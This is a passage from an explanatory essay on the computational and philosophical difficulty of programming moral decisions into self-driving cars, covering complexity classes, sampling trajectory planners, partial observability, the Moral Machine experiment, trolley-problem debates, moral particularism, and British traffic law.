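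Three classes of yes-or-no problem describe how hard these tests are. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those for which every "no" does. For example, testing whether a plan satisfies do-no-harm is in co-NP, because a list of actions whose omission would have avoided the harm is a quickly checkable proof that it doesn't. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP and co-NP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can solve the complete problems in these classes, though nobody has proved it.

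| Principle | What the program must rule out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | A bad action in the plan | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Harm that skipping some actions would have avoided | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | Harm that the plan needs to reach its goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | A bad action or goal, harm as a means, or a bad overall result | co-NP-complete |
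| Asimov's First Law | Harm that some other plan would have avoided | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | Another plan with a better result | PSPACE-complete |

These results support the common assumption for only one kind of rule. Asimov's First Law is also a rule, but testing a plan against it is as hard as the utilitarian test because the answer depends on everything else the robot could have done. The deontological test takes little computation because someone has already made the moral judgement. In the version of the trolley problem with the man on the bridge, the program rejects pushing him because Lindner and his co-authors gave pushing a value of −1.

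The comparison also covers only the judging of finished plans. Lindner and colleagues prove that the utilitarian test is hard by constructing a case in which the given plan is the best one only if a second, unrelated planning problem has no solution. The difficulty therefore comes from finding out whether a plan exists. An agent that follows rules faces the same difficulty when it has to find its own plan, because it must search the permitted actions for a sequence that reaches its goal. Solovey reports in *Complexity of Planning* (2020) that many forms of robot motion planning are hard even without moral requirements, and that engineers widely use methods that may fail to find a path when one exists.

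Unlike driving, this setting has no chance events, no hidden facts and no other people who react to what the agent does. But it allows plans of any length, which a car doesn't need.

### Two conditions for a cheap rule

Stenseke points out that a rule of the form "in situation *X*, do *Y*" works only if the machine recognises *X* correctly and *Y* is the right response every time *X* occurs. If both conditions hold and the machine has a stored response for every situation, it can act in constant time, meaning that the lookup takes no longer as the number of situations grows. However, someone has to foresee every situation, and the machine needs enough memory to store all the responses.

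One rule might be that a car must stop if a pedestrian is on a crossing. To meet the first condition, the car has to tell a person on the crossing from a person waiting beside it, and from a picture of a person on the side of a van. The second condition fails if the person on the crossing is a police officer waving the car through. Designers can add an exception for police officers, but then the car has to recognise uniforms and hand signals. Like the exception for crossing a solid line, this helps to meet the second condition but makes the first harder to meet.

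Rules that need little computation while driving let the car respond quickly because people and computers have already done most of the work at the design stage. People have to decide which response is right in each situation and train the perception software to tell the situations apart. Rule consequentialists would add that someone has to work out the consequences of adopting each rule.

Harm-minimising designs also do some of their work before the car is on the road. The Munich planner's harm formula is quick to use while driving because Geisslinger and colleagues had already fitted it to crash records. In a situation the designers didn't foresee, a table of rules may have no entry, while a harm formula still returns a number, though that number may be badly wrong.

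How much work it takes to implement a rule also depends on the machine that follows it. Stenseke compares a car with a social robot in a classroom. For the car, "do not harm others" translates fairly easily into avoiding collisions, but the robot could cause harm in countless ways that its designers would have to consider.

### Comparing a few hundred trajectories

Complexity results like these describe the worst cases of a problem, with no limit on its size. Stenseke acknowledges that an exponential method can be fine if the problem always stays small, and engineers work hard to keep a planner's problem small.

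A planner that chooses one of five accelerations every half second has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences over three seconds, and more than 150 billion over eight. A sampling planner avoids this by choosing only where the car should end up. The planner in *FRENETIX* (Trauth, Moller and colleagues, 2024) combines several durations, final speeds and sideways positions, and draws a smooth curve from the car's current state to each end point. Eight durations, ten speeds and ten positions, for example, would give 800 trajectories. The planner discards those the car can't physically drive and sorts the rest by a penalty score. It then takes the lowest-scoring one that neither hits anything nor leaves the road.

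This turns the choice into Stenseke's easy case, because the planner treats each whole trajectory as a single action. On a powerful desktop computer, FRENETIX took about 8 milliseconds to generate 800 trajectories, check that the car could drive them and calculate their costs, and 717 milliseconds to do the same for 90,000. It solved 1,539 of 1,750 simulated scenarios and collided in 143. Trauth and colleagues attribute about 40% of the collisions to wrong predictions or to other road users.

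The computers that carmakers can certify for safety functions are often much slower. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Tungka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar planner on a processor built for cars, with a three-second horizon and no obstacles.

| Trajectories compared | Time per cycle | Distance travelled at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 288 ms | 5.8 m |
| 64 | 1,138 ms | 22.8 m |
| 100 | 1,775 ms | 35.5 m |

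Each trajectory adds about 18 milliseconds of computing time. Moller and colleagues consider this too slow for a main planner, but suitable for a backup that takes over if the main one fails. The timing is predictable, with every cycle within about 3 milliseconds of the average. This matters because a trajectory is useful only if it is ready before the deadline. A desktop computer was faster on average but sometimes slowed sharply when running other software.

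A planner can also look further ahead if it chooses its path and speed separately. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had installed in dozens of cars. It plans at least eight seconds or 200 metres ahead, and its designers wanted it to react to emergencies within 100 milliseconds. It chooses a path first, then a speed along that path. With 100 paths and 100 speed profiles, this means comparing 200 options instead of 10,000 combinations, but the planner may miss the best combination when other vehicles are moving. It treats traffic rules as hard constraints but decides case by case whether to yield, overtake or edge past an obstacle, so a mixed design can work within these limits.

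In a sampling planner, checking rules takes less computation than estimating harm, but not exponentially less. Suppose the planner compares 800 trajectories, each with 30 moments in time, and ten road users are nearby. Checking a minimum distance from everyone takes up to 240,000 comparisons. Estimating the risk to everyone takes as many calculations, each with more arithmetic. Rules save more computation when the planner can stop early. FRENETIX stops checking for collisions once one trajectory passes, but a planner that minimises total risk generally has to estimate the risk of every trajectory.

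Sampling makes the problem manageable, but it changes the moral standard from choosing the least harmful trajectory to choosing the least harmful one in the sample. Moller and colleagues warn that a small sample may miss a feasible manoeuvre. If the only safe gap lies between two sampled positions, a harm-minimising planner may hit someone unnecessarily, and a rule-based planner may find no trajectory that obeys its rules even though one exists.

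Stenseke argues that anyone who accepts an approximate answer has to justify how far it may be from the best one. He imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation only 50. The gap is usually smaller in driving, because two trajectories a few centimetres apart mostly have similar results. But near the edge of an obstacle, that distance can separate a miss from a collision, so a planner may need to sample trajectories more densely in an emergency, when it has the least time.

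A short planning horizon also leaves out later consequences. A car that plans only three seconds ahead can't predict that it will be stuck on a railway crossing in ten seconds. A rule against entering the crossing until there is space on the far side prevents this, and the car only has to check for that space. Following the rule takes much less computation than predicting the consequences, because its writers already knew that a train could hit a car stopped on the tracks.

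### Acting on part of the scene

The planner described so far has an accurate picture of its surroundings. A real car must act without knowing everything relevant about the scene, a condition called partial observability. Roff gives several reasons for this: sensors have limited range and accuracy, objects hide other objects, and the scene changes while the computer processes the data. At 20 m/s, a car moves two metres during a processing delay of a tenth of a second.

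The standard mathematical model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't fully observe the state of the world, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It updates the belief after every action and observation, and a policy specifies an action for each belief. For example, a car approaching a parked van might assign a 2% probability to a child being behind it. Because a POMDP accounts for the value of information, the best action may be to move out slightly just to get a better view.

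This makes planning much harder, because a plan has to include a response to each thing the car might see. Suppose the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and after each step it either sees a child or doesn't. A two-step plan needs one action for the first step and one for each of the two observations that might follow. That makes three choices with three options each, or 27 possible plans. A three-step plan needs seven choices, which gives 2,187 possible plans. If each step lasts half a second, a four-step plan covers only two seconds, but it needs 15 choices, which gives more than 14 million possible plans.

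Stenseke reports that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite and undecidable when it is infinite, which means that no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon case. Roff notes that researchers make these problems manageable with simplifying assumptions and approximations, but then have no guarantee that the car will choose the best action.

Rule-based cars also have to deal with uncertainty. The rule "Stop if a pedestrian is on the crossing" is incomplete if the car's software gives a 5% probability that the shape ahead is a pedestrian. Designers have to choose the probability at which the rule applies. A low threshold causes needless stops, and a high one makes the car sometimes fail to stop for a person, so designers have to weigh these consequences in advance. A harm-minimising planner uses the 5% directly in its risk estimate.

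A rule can assume the worst, so the car doesn't have to estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden from view. FRENETIX has an optional module that can place imaginary "phantom" objects in areas the car can't see. Suppose designers require the car to be able to stop for a child who might step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it can go no faster than about 30 km/h, a limit it can calculate very quickly.

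But the car will then slow to 30 km/h for every parked van, even on streets where children almost never appear, so journeys will take longer. If the designers apply this worst-case rule only near schools and playgrounds, they are relying on a probability again, although they estimated it before the car set off. A harm-minimising car could adjust its speed to each street, but it would need more information than the worst-case rule does. It would need a good estimate of how often children step out on each street, and an estimate that was too low would put them in danger.

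Faster computers help only with some of these problems. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes two trolley cases that show the difference. In the first, an agent sees a woman pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and shoots her to save them. The agent doesn't know that the switch has rusted and won't move, so the shot does needless harm.

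In the second, a robot has to decide whether to release an engineer suspected of sabotage. It has the full source code of the switch software she wrote, and should release her only if the code never sends a trolley onto a closed track. All the facts are available, but Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give the right answer for every possible program.

The second case has little to do with a car's choices on the road, because the car doesn't have to judge arbitrary software while driving. The first case is much closer to ordinary driving. When a parked van hides the pavement, a faster processor lets the car compare more trajectories but doesn't reveal whether a child is standing there.

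## Counting the situations a designer would have to settle

A better view of the pavement would show whether a child is standing behind the van, but not how much it matters that the person is a child. Being a child is a qualitative moral variable, a morally relevant feature of a situation that isn't a measured quantity. Other examples are being at fault for the danger and having agreed to a risk.

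A car can measure a cyclist's speed, and a harm formula can estimate how much harm each extra metre per second would add, but no sensor measures fault. The car may record that a pedestrian stepped out two seconds after the light turned red, but someone has to decide whether that counts as fault and how much difference it makes. Some qualitative variables depend on a measured one, as childhood depends on age, but someone still has to choose the age at which childhood ends.

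Qualitative variables also differ from uncertain ones. A car can be unsure of a speed but sure that a pedestrian is a child. Similarly, a 30% chance that a pedestrian is entirely to blame differs from certainty that she is 30% to blame. Better data about the traffic light could settle whether she is entirely to blame, but not how large her share of the blame should be.

### An argument from combinations

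There are too many possible motions to search, so planners compare only a sample, since similar paths usually have similar results. Before the car is sold, designers have a separate combinatorial problem because they must decide the right choice in each kind of situation. It is harder to skip cases here, because changing one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a pedestrian had a green light, might change the right choice completely. A faster computer wouldn't help people make these moral judgements.

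Sceptics can use this problem to argue that nobody could finish programming a car to act morally:

1. Many qualitative features matter morally in traffic.
2. These features can occur in any combination.
3. The right choice depends on the whole combination, so a judgement about one combination may not carry over to another.
4. Designers have to settle each combination before the car goes on the road.
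5. There are too many combinations, so designers can't finish the task.

In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) support the claim that many features matter by arguing that the people who plan a car's response to accidents can and should take into account anything they think is morally relevant. In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) suggests that the right choice in one dilemma might be wrong in the next, because small changes in people's ages, relationships or responsibilities might matter.

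### A billion descriptions or six weights

Suppose five people are in or near the car, and designers care about six yes-or-no questions for each: whether the person is a child, is breaking a traffic rule, caused the danger, has agreed to the risk, is unable to get out of the way, and is riding in the car.

The six answers give 2⁶ = 64 possible profiles for each person. Five people give 64⁵ = 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible descriptions. A committee that settled one description every minute, without a break, would need more than 2,000 years to get through them all.

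Many of these descriptions differ only in which person has which profile. If the people are interchangeable, designers only need to know how many people have each profile, and the number of descriptions falls to:

$$\binom{64+5-1}{5} = 10{,}424{,}128$$

The committee would now need about 20 years. Some of these combinations could never occur on a real road, but even if only one in a thousand could, more than 10,000 would remain.

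The work shrinks much further if judgements carry over from one situation to another. Suppose harm to a person counts the same whoever else is present, and harms add up across people. Designers then need only 64 values, one for each profile, and the car can add them up for any group. If the effects of features also add up within a person, designers need only six weights, plus a starting value for someone with none of the six features.

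The effects of features may not simply add up. Suppose the starting value is 10, being a child adds 3, and breaking a traffic rule subtracts 2. A child who breaks a rule then has a value of 11. If the designers think children shouldn't be blamed for breaking traffic rules, the value should be 13. They can fix this with one more weight that adds 2 for any child who breaks a rule. This weight applies in every situation that includes such a child.

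Six features form 15 pairs, so a weight for every pair brings the total to 21.

| What the designers assume | Judgements needed with six features | With ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Every description needs its own judgement | 1,073,741,824 | about 1,126 trillion |
| Every description needs its own judgement, but people are interchangeable | 10,424,128 | about 9.5 trillion |
| Harms add up across people | 64 | 1,024 |
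| Harms add up across people, and features add up within a person, with a correction for each pair | 21 | 55 |
| Harms add up across people, and features add up within a person | 6 | 10 |

Features of different people may also interact. A child's situation might seem different if the adult beside her is the one breaking the rule. Correcting for every pair of features across two people adds only 21 weights to the six-feature case.

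The count alone therefore proves little, since the same people and the same features could leave designers with a billion judgements or six. The argument depends on a strong version of its premise about combination, in which interactions among many features and several people at once often change the right choice in ways that designers couldn't work out from simpler cases. The weaker premise that some features interact isn't enough to support it.

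A sceptic can reply that a short list of corrections is useful only if designers can work out what belongs on it. One very large experiment gives some idea of how hard that would be.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each dilemma, the car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against a signal, and swerving would kill a man, a woman and a boy in the car. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

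The researchers built it because ordinary surveys can't cover enough cases. A survey can test whether people would rather save younger people or a larger number of people, but combining a dozen such preferences produces millions of scenarios.

The Moral Machine experiment tested nine factors. Six concerned the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

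Twenty characters can form 53,129 groups of up to five, and these groups could be paired in more than a billion ways. Awad and colleagues avoided most of these pairings by designing nearly every dilemma around one of the six character factors. To test gender, for instance, they matched each male character with his female counterpart, such as a male athlete with a female athlete. The seven such pairs allow only 791 comparisons between groups of up to five.

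| Factor | Possible comparisons between groups |
|---|---|
| Number of characters | 1,168,629 |
| Species | 193,038 |
| Social status | 58,547 |
| Gender | 791 |
| Age | 461 |
| Fitness | 461 |
| Total | 1,421,927 |

Each comparison came in 18 versions. Either group could be the one that died if the car stayed on course (two options). Both groups could be pedestrians, or either one could be in the car (three options). The crossing could have no signal, or a given group could be obeying or breaking the law (three options). Across all comparisons, there were 25,594,686 possible dilemmas, not counting some that the website generated completely at random.

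Even 40 million answers couldn't cover all the possible dilemmas. A full session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one chosen at random, so each factor received roughly 6 million answers. That was enough for more than 400 answers to each possible gender dilemma, but there were about 21 million possible dilemmas about the number of characters, so most of those can't have received any.

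### Nine averages

The researchers didn't need an answer to every dilemma, because they estimated the average effect of each factor. For age, the effect is:

$$\Delta P = \sum_{r} \Pr(r)\,\big[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{younger}, r) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{older}, r)\big]$$

Here *r* is a combination of the other features, such as "pedestrians, crossing legally, in the car's path", and Pr(*r*) is that combination's weight in the average. The brackets contain the difference between how often people spared the younger group and the older one. Because the website assigned features at random, the younger and older groups were alike on average in everything else, so the difference measures the effect of age.

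Passengers don't have a crossing signal to obey, so the researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without signals. Other researchers, including Takemoto (2026) in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, have reused the nine effects to compare language models' choices with people's.

People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, so people spared the younger group about three times out of four. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or roughly 53% against 47%. People also tended to spare women, fit characters, those with higher status and those crossing legally, and they slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers.

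Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries by their preferences into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, the last centred on Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

An average can hide how much an effect depends on the situation. If the preference for the young averages 0.49 across legal and illegal crossings, weighted equally, it could be 0.49 in both, or 0.90 when the young cross legally and 0.08 when they don't. A designer who knew only the average would give age the right weight in the first case and the wrong weight in almost every dilemma in the second. An average could even hide that a feature counts for someone in one situation and against them in another.

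Awad and colleagues checked for some interactions between factors by recalculating the effects separately for passengers and pedestrians, for legal and illegal crossings, and for staying and swerving. These checks can reveal interactions between two factors, but not those that appear only when three or more combine.

Averages also hide disagreement. If people spare the younger group three times out of four on average, three-quarters of them may always choose the young while the rest always choose the old, or everyone may choose the young in three-quarters of their dilemmas. In the first case, a car that always favoured the young would contradict a quarter of the public on every such dilemma. In the second, it would miss distinctions that everyone makes.

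The people who answered weren't a representative sample either. They chose to visit the website, and most of those who completed its survey were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties.

### How well adding up predicts people's choices

Researchers can also use answers to the Moral Machine to test whether adding up the features of each side predicts whom people spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15.2 million answers, all from dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides. Their simple model had 22 numbers: a value for each of the 20 characters, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. It added up the numbers for each side and predicted that people would spare the side with the higher total.

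| Method | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| All 22 numbers, added up | 75.6% |
| The 22 numbers plus selected interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network with over 3,000 parameters | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling, because people who disagree about the same dilemma can't all match one prediction. The neural network could learn any combination of features, yet it beat simply adding the features up by only 1.2 percentage points. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) also reached 77% with a small network in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) takes adding up further by breaking the characters themselves down into features such as age and gender and weighing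 those against each other.

These results count against the strong premise about combination, but the simple model's average accuracy hides some large errors. In one kind of dilemma, the car could either stay on course and hit a person crossing illegally or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. The model added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and the total outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. For one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% of people would let the car hit the person, but only 30% did.

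Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a general preference for humans over animals. The model then did badly when the human was a criminal, because people were less willing to spare criminals, so it needed an exception.

Another mistake involved features of different people. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and the researchers then add another woman to each side. In an additive model the two extra women cancel out, so the prediction stays the same. People's choices also stayed much the same, unless the girl's side was crossing illegally. Then they penalised her side more when an adult was with her, perhaps because they thought the adult should have known better. In a separate experiment, three of the four differences the researchers expected from this pattern were statistically significant.

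Finding such corrections took a lot of data. The 42 inputs that describe each dilemma form more than 11,000 three-way combinations. Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the simple model and the neural network disagreed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added a feature to account for it, rather than trying to interpret every combination. This answers part of the sceptic's reply, because people could find a short list of corrections that was enough to make the simple model match the network.

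But the method could only find interactions among features that the website included. The website couldn't show whether someone had agreed to a risk, for example. The sceptic can also point out that predicting what most people choose doesn't establish what is right. People clicking through 13 dilemmas may add features up because it is quick, even when more careful thought would change their answer. And a car that gets most dilemmas right could still do something terrible in an unusual one.

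### Whether designers have to settle each case

The argument also assumes that designers must settle each combination in advance. One objection is that cars will almost never face such dilemmas. Himmelreich doesn't accept rarity alone as a reason to ignore them, because rare situations will still happen eventually, and the car will then do something. Awad and colleagues likewise argue that society needs to agree beforehand, however rare the cases are.

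Himmelreich's own objection is that these dilemmas may hardly be possible, because the car must be unable to avoid a crash but still able to choose whom to harm. Suppose a pedestrian appears in front of a car that could swerve into a wall. If the car is going slowly, it may have time to choose, but the wall would probably only injure the passenger, while the car might kill the pedestrian. If it is going fast enough for either crash to be fatal, it may have too little control to choose. Similarly, in the Moral Machine, the brakes fail but the car can still identify everyone and steer perfectly, but in a real car one mechanical failure may make others more likely.

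Himmelreich presents this as a worry that depends on engineering facts, and it doesn't remove every hard case. If a slow car must either risk a pedestrian's life or injure its passenger, the choice is still a moral one, even though the two harms are unequal.

Nyholm and Smids argue that trolley cases are a poor model for programming cars even where a crash is unavoidable. They imagine a truck heading straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, where it would probably kill an elderly pedestrian. In a trolley case the outcomes are certain, but the car has to estimate the truck's weight and speed, whether the truck driver will brake, and whether the pedestrian will jump aside. Many people who would object to swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian might accept a 1% chance of doing so. Trolley cases also set aside moral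 and legal responsibility, which designers can't ignore.

These are good reasons not to copy the answers to trolley cases into a car. But they make the designers' task larger, because Nyholm and Smids want designers to consider more features than a trolley case contains, as well as probabilities.

Himmelreich's emphasis on ordinary driving does more to reduce the number of situations a designer would have to settle. He would rather designers worked on questions such as how fast to approach a crossing with a poor view. The answer applies to every car that runs the program. A single policy of slowing down covers a huge number of possibilities for who might be at the crossing, and the car can follow it without knowing whether the pedestrian is a child or at fault.

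Designers still have to decide how much delay to accept for added safety, and who bears the remaining risk. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) calls this a continuous trolley problem and argues that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" can't avoid it.

### What trolley cases could be for

Keeling (2019) replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that critics have mistaken the purpose of trolley cases. Physicists use the ideal gas law although no ideal gas exists, because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Trolley cases could similarly show which properties of an action matter morally, even if no car ever faces such a case.

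Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the motorcycle hit the crowd, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving everyone else. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

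Keeling answers the objection about uncertainty by separating the value of an outcome from its probability. A car that maximises expected value needs both. Trolley cases help to set the values, which are then weighted by probability.

This can explain why people might accept a 1% risk to the pedestrian in the truck example. Suppose designers treat killing a pedestrian as ten times as bad as letting a passenger die, and all five passengers will die unless the car swerves. If swerving would certainly kill the pedestrian, it scores 10 and staying scores 5. The car chooses the lower score, so it stays in its lane. If the chance of killing the pedestrian is only 1%, swerving scores 0.1 and the car swerves. A single judgement about how much worse killing is than letting die gives an answer at every probability. This approach wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks killing is forbidden whatever the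 numbers, and Himmelreich doubts that principles for certain outcomes extend so easily to uncertain ones.

The two also disagree about who should decide. Himmelreich argues that people disagree deeply about morality, so society needs a political compromise more than a solution to a moral problem. Keeling agrees that a car's values need broad public acceptance but argues that acceptance is not enough, because the public could agree on something immoral.

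Some philosophers have proposed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Keeling concedes to the critics that cars can't make decisions this way, because they lack enough information about the people involved and their software often learns its behaviour instead of following explicit principles. Keeling thinks trolley cases should instead inform the engineers, philosophers and others who design the car.

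Designers then have to settle in advance only which properties matter and how much, rather than a verdict for each combination of features. But this helps only if a property that matters in a simple case matters in much the same way on a real road. Keeling thinks we should assume it does unless there is good reason to believe otherwise. Himmelreich holds that whether a principle extends from one situation to another is itself a moral question. If designers had to answer that question separately for every new combination, they would again have more than ten million descriptions to consider.

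## Whether moral features change their meaning with the situation

Keeling assumes that a feature that matters in a simple case will usually matter in much the same way on a real road. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that we can rely on this. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count for an act in one situation, count against it in another, and make no difference in a third.

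A person standing in the road is normally a reason to stop. But if that person is a police officer waving the car on, her presence is part of the reason to drive past, because stopping would block the junction she is trying to clear. The meaning of a raised hand varies even more. From an officer facing the traffic it means "stop", from a driver waiting at a junction it often means "go ahead", and from someone on the pavement it may only be a greeting.

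Holism is a stronger claim than the idea that one reason can outweigh another. Dancy imagines someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red to her, she has no reason at all to think it is red, not just a weak reason outweighed by a stronger one to think it is blue. On this view, the officer's presence likewise gives the driver no reason to stop, not even a small one outweighed by the officer's signal.

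Two kinds of moral principle run into trouble if a feature's moral meaning changes with the situation. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain type is wrong, whatever else is true of it. Under a contributory principle, a feature always counts in favour of an act or always counts against it, although other features may outweigh it. A hard constraint resembles an absolute principle, and a fixed weight in a cost function resembles a contributory one. If a feature sometimes counts the other way, a fixed weight will sometimes push the car towards the wrong action.

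Designers could repair the principle by adding conditions. Dancy does this with a principle about promises. A promise to do something is a reason to do it, unless the act is immoral or someone forced the promise out of you, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. A rule about people in the road could grow in the same way. The car should stop for a person unless she is an officer waving it on, but it should still stop if she is waving to the next lane or if a child has just run out behind her.

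Dancy adds that even a finished list wouldn't be a reason. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count in favour of keeping it but doesn't itself count in favour. This distinction matters to a theory of reasons, but much less to engineers, who need the car to stop and go at the right times and so worry about whether the list ends.

### McDowell on moral codes

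In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that no list of rules could capture what a good person knows. He gives the example of a kind person, who notices when other people's feelings call for a response and when they don't, such as when someone else's rights matter more. McDowell compares this ability to perception.

McDowell objects to the natural explanation, that the person deduces what to do from a general principle she knows and a fact she notices about the situation. He argues that this works only if principles can capture her moral outlook, which he finds quite implausible for any reasonably adult outlook. However carefully she wrote her rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her, even though she hadn't changed her mind. The formula that stranded a car on the wrong side of a solid line is a small example, since its author never wanted the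 car to stay there.

McDowell expects objections from people who think consistent behaviour must come from a principle someone could state. He answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers fitted the rule we had in mind, but they also fitted another one. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, we shouldn't picture understanding a rule as an inner mechanism that guarantees the next step.

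This second argument does little to show that morality is hard to program, because "add 2" is about as easy to program as anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) makes the related point that if the argument about rules works, it applies wherever people use concepts or reason, so it doesn't reveal anything special about morality. A sceptic about self-driving cars has to rely on McDowell's first claim, that exceptions will keep turning up.

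### From weapons to cars

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this claim against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher's blog, sets out their argument in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
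2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

They treat the first premise as fairly obvious, since programmers give robots step-by-step instructions. They support the second by citing McDowell, Dancy, and other philosophers who think people need judgement to apply any principle. They leave open what moral judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness or practical wisdom, for example, but they think no programmed machine could have it.

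None of these steps depends on the machine being a weapon, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also considered driverless cars. They thought the advantage of such cars would come from making fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, not from better moral judgement. They hoped their case against weapons wouldn't also count against cars, but accepted that this might be unavoidable.

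Danaher tests the argument by comparing a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Many people would prefer the weapon. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that combatants in war must do what morality requires and do it for the right reasons.

That reply is much weaker for cars. Under the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, British courts judge careless driving by the way a person drives, and a driver who stops at a red light only to avoid a fine has still stopped. If a car reliably does what a good driver would do, few people will mind that it has no moral reasons of its own. The argument therefore matters for cars only if being unable to codify morality would make them drive badly.

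Dancy's work supports the second premise less than it may seem to. The strongest version of his view that he thinks defensible is that moral thought does not depend on having a suitable supply of moral principles, though there may be some. People might judge well without using principles even if some very long set of principles would give the same answers.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawmakers have the same difficulty with general words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, first in a 1958 article and then in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart said that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they have a core of clear cases and a margin of doubtful ones.

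Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove the doubtful cases in advance. They don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. They banned vehicles to protect peace and quiet, but until someone arrives with a toy car, they haven't considered how much quiet they would give up for a child's enjoyment. More computing power wouldn't help, because the lawmakers haven't yet made the decision that a computer would need to look up.

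Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied in 1958 that even a word's core meaning doesn't settle whether a rule applies. He imagined people wanting to put a working military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether a rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller concluded that readers have to consider a rule's purpose even in clear cases. A self-driving car has the same problem when it correctly identifies a solid line and a parked truck, but its rule gives the wrong result.

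Hart noted that in some areas lawmakers expect so much variation that they set an open standard, such as "due care", instead of writing detailed rules. Courts then decide afterwards whether someone met it. Under Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, for example, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts consider the circumstances the driver knew about and those the driver should have known about. According to the CPS's *Road Traffic*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, driving is dangerous if it falls far below the same standard and the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver.

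An open standard lets a court respond to features that nobody listed. If a driver hits a pedestrian after misreading an officer's wave, the court can ask where the officer was looking and what the driver could see, even if no lawmaker has written a rule about waving.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain has extended this standard to self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The use of these vehicles must also make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

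The Act's definitions are also open to interpretation. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "safely" if it meets "an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. A vehicle that occasionally breaks traffic law can still meet the second definition.

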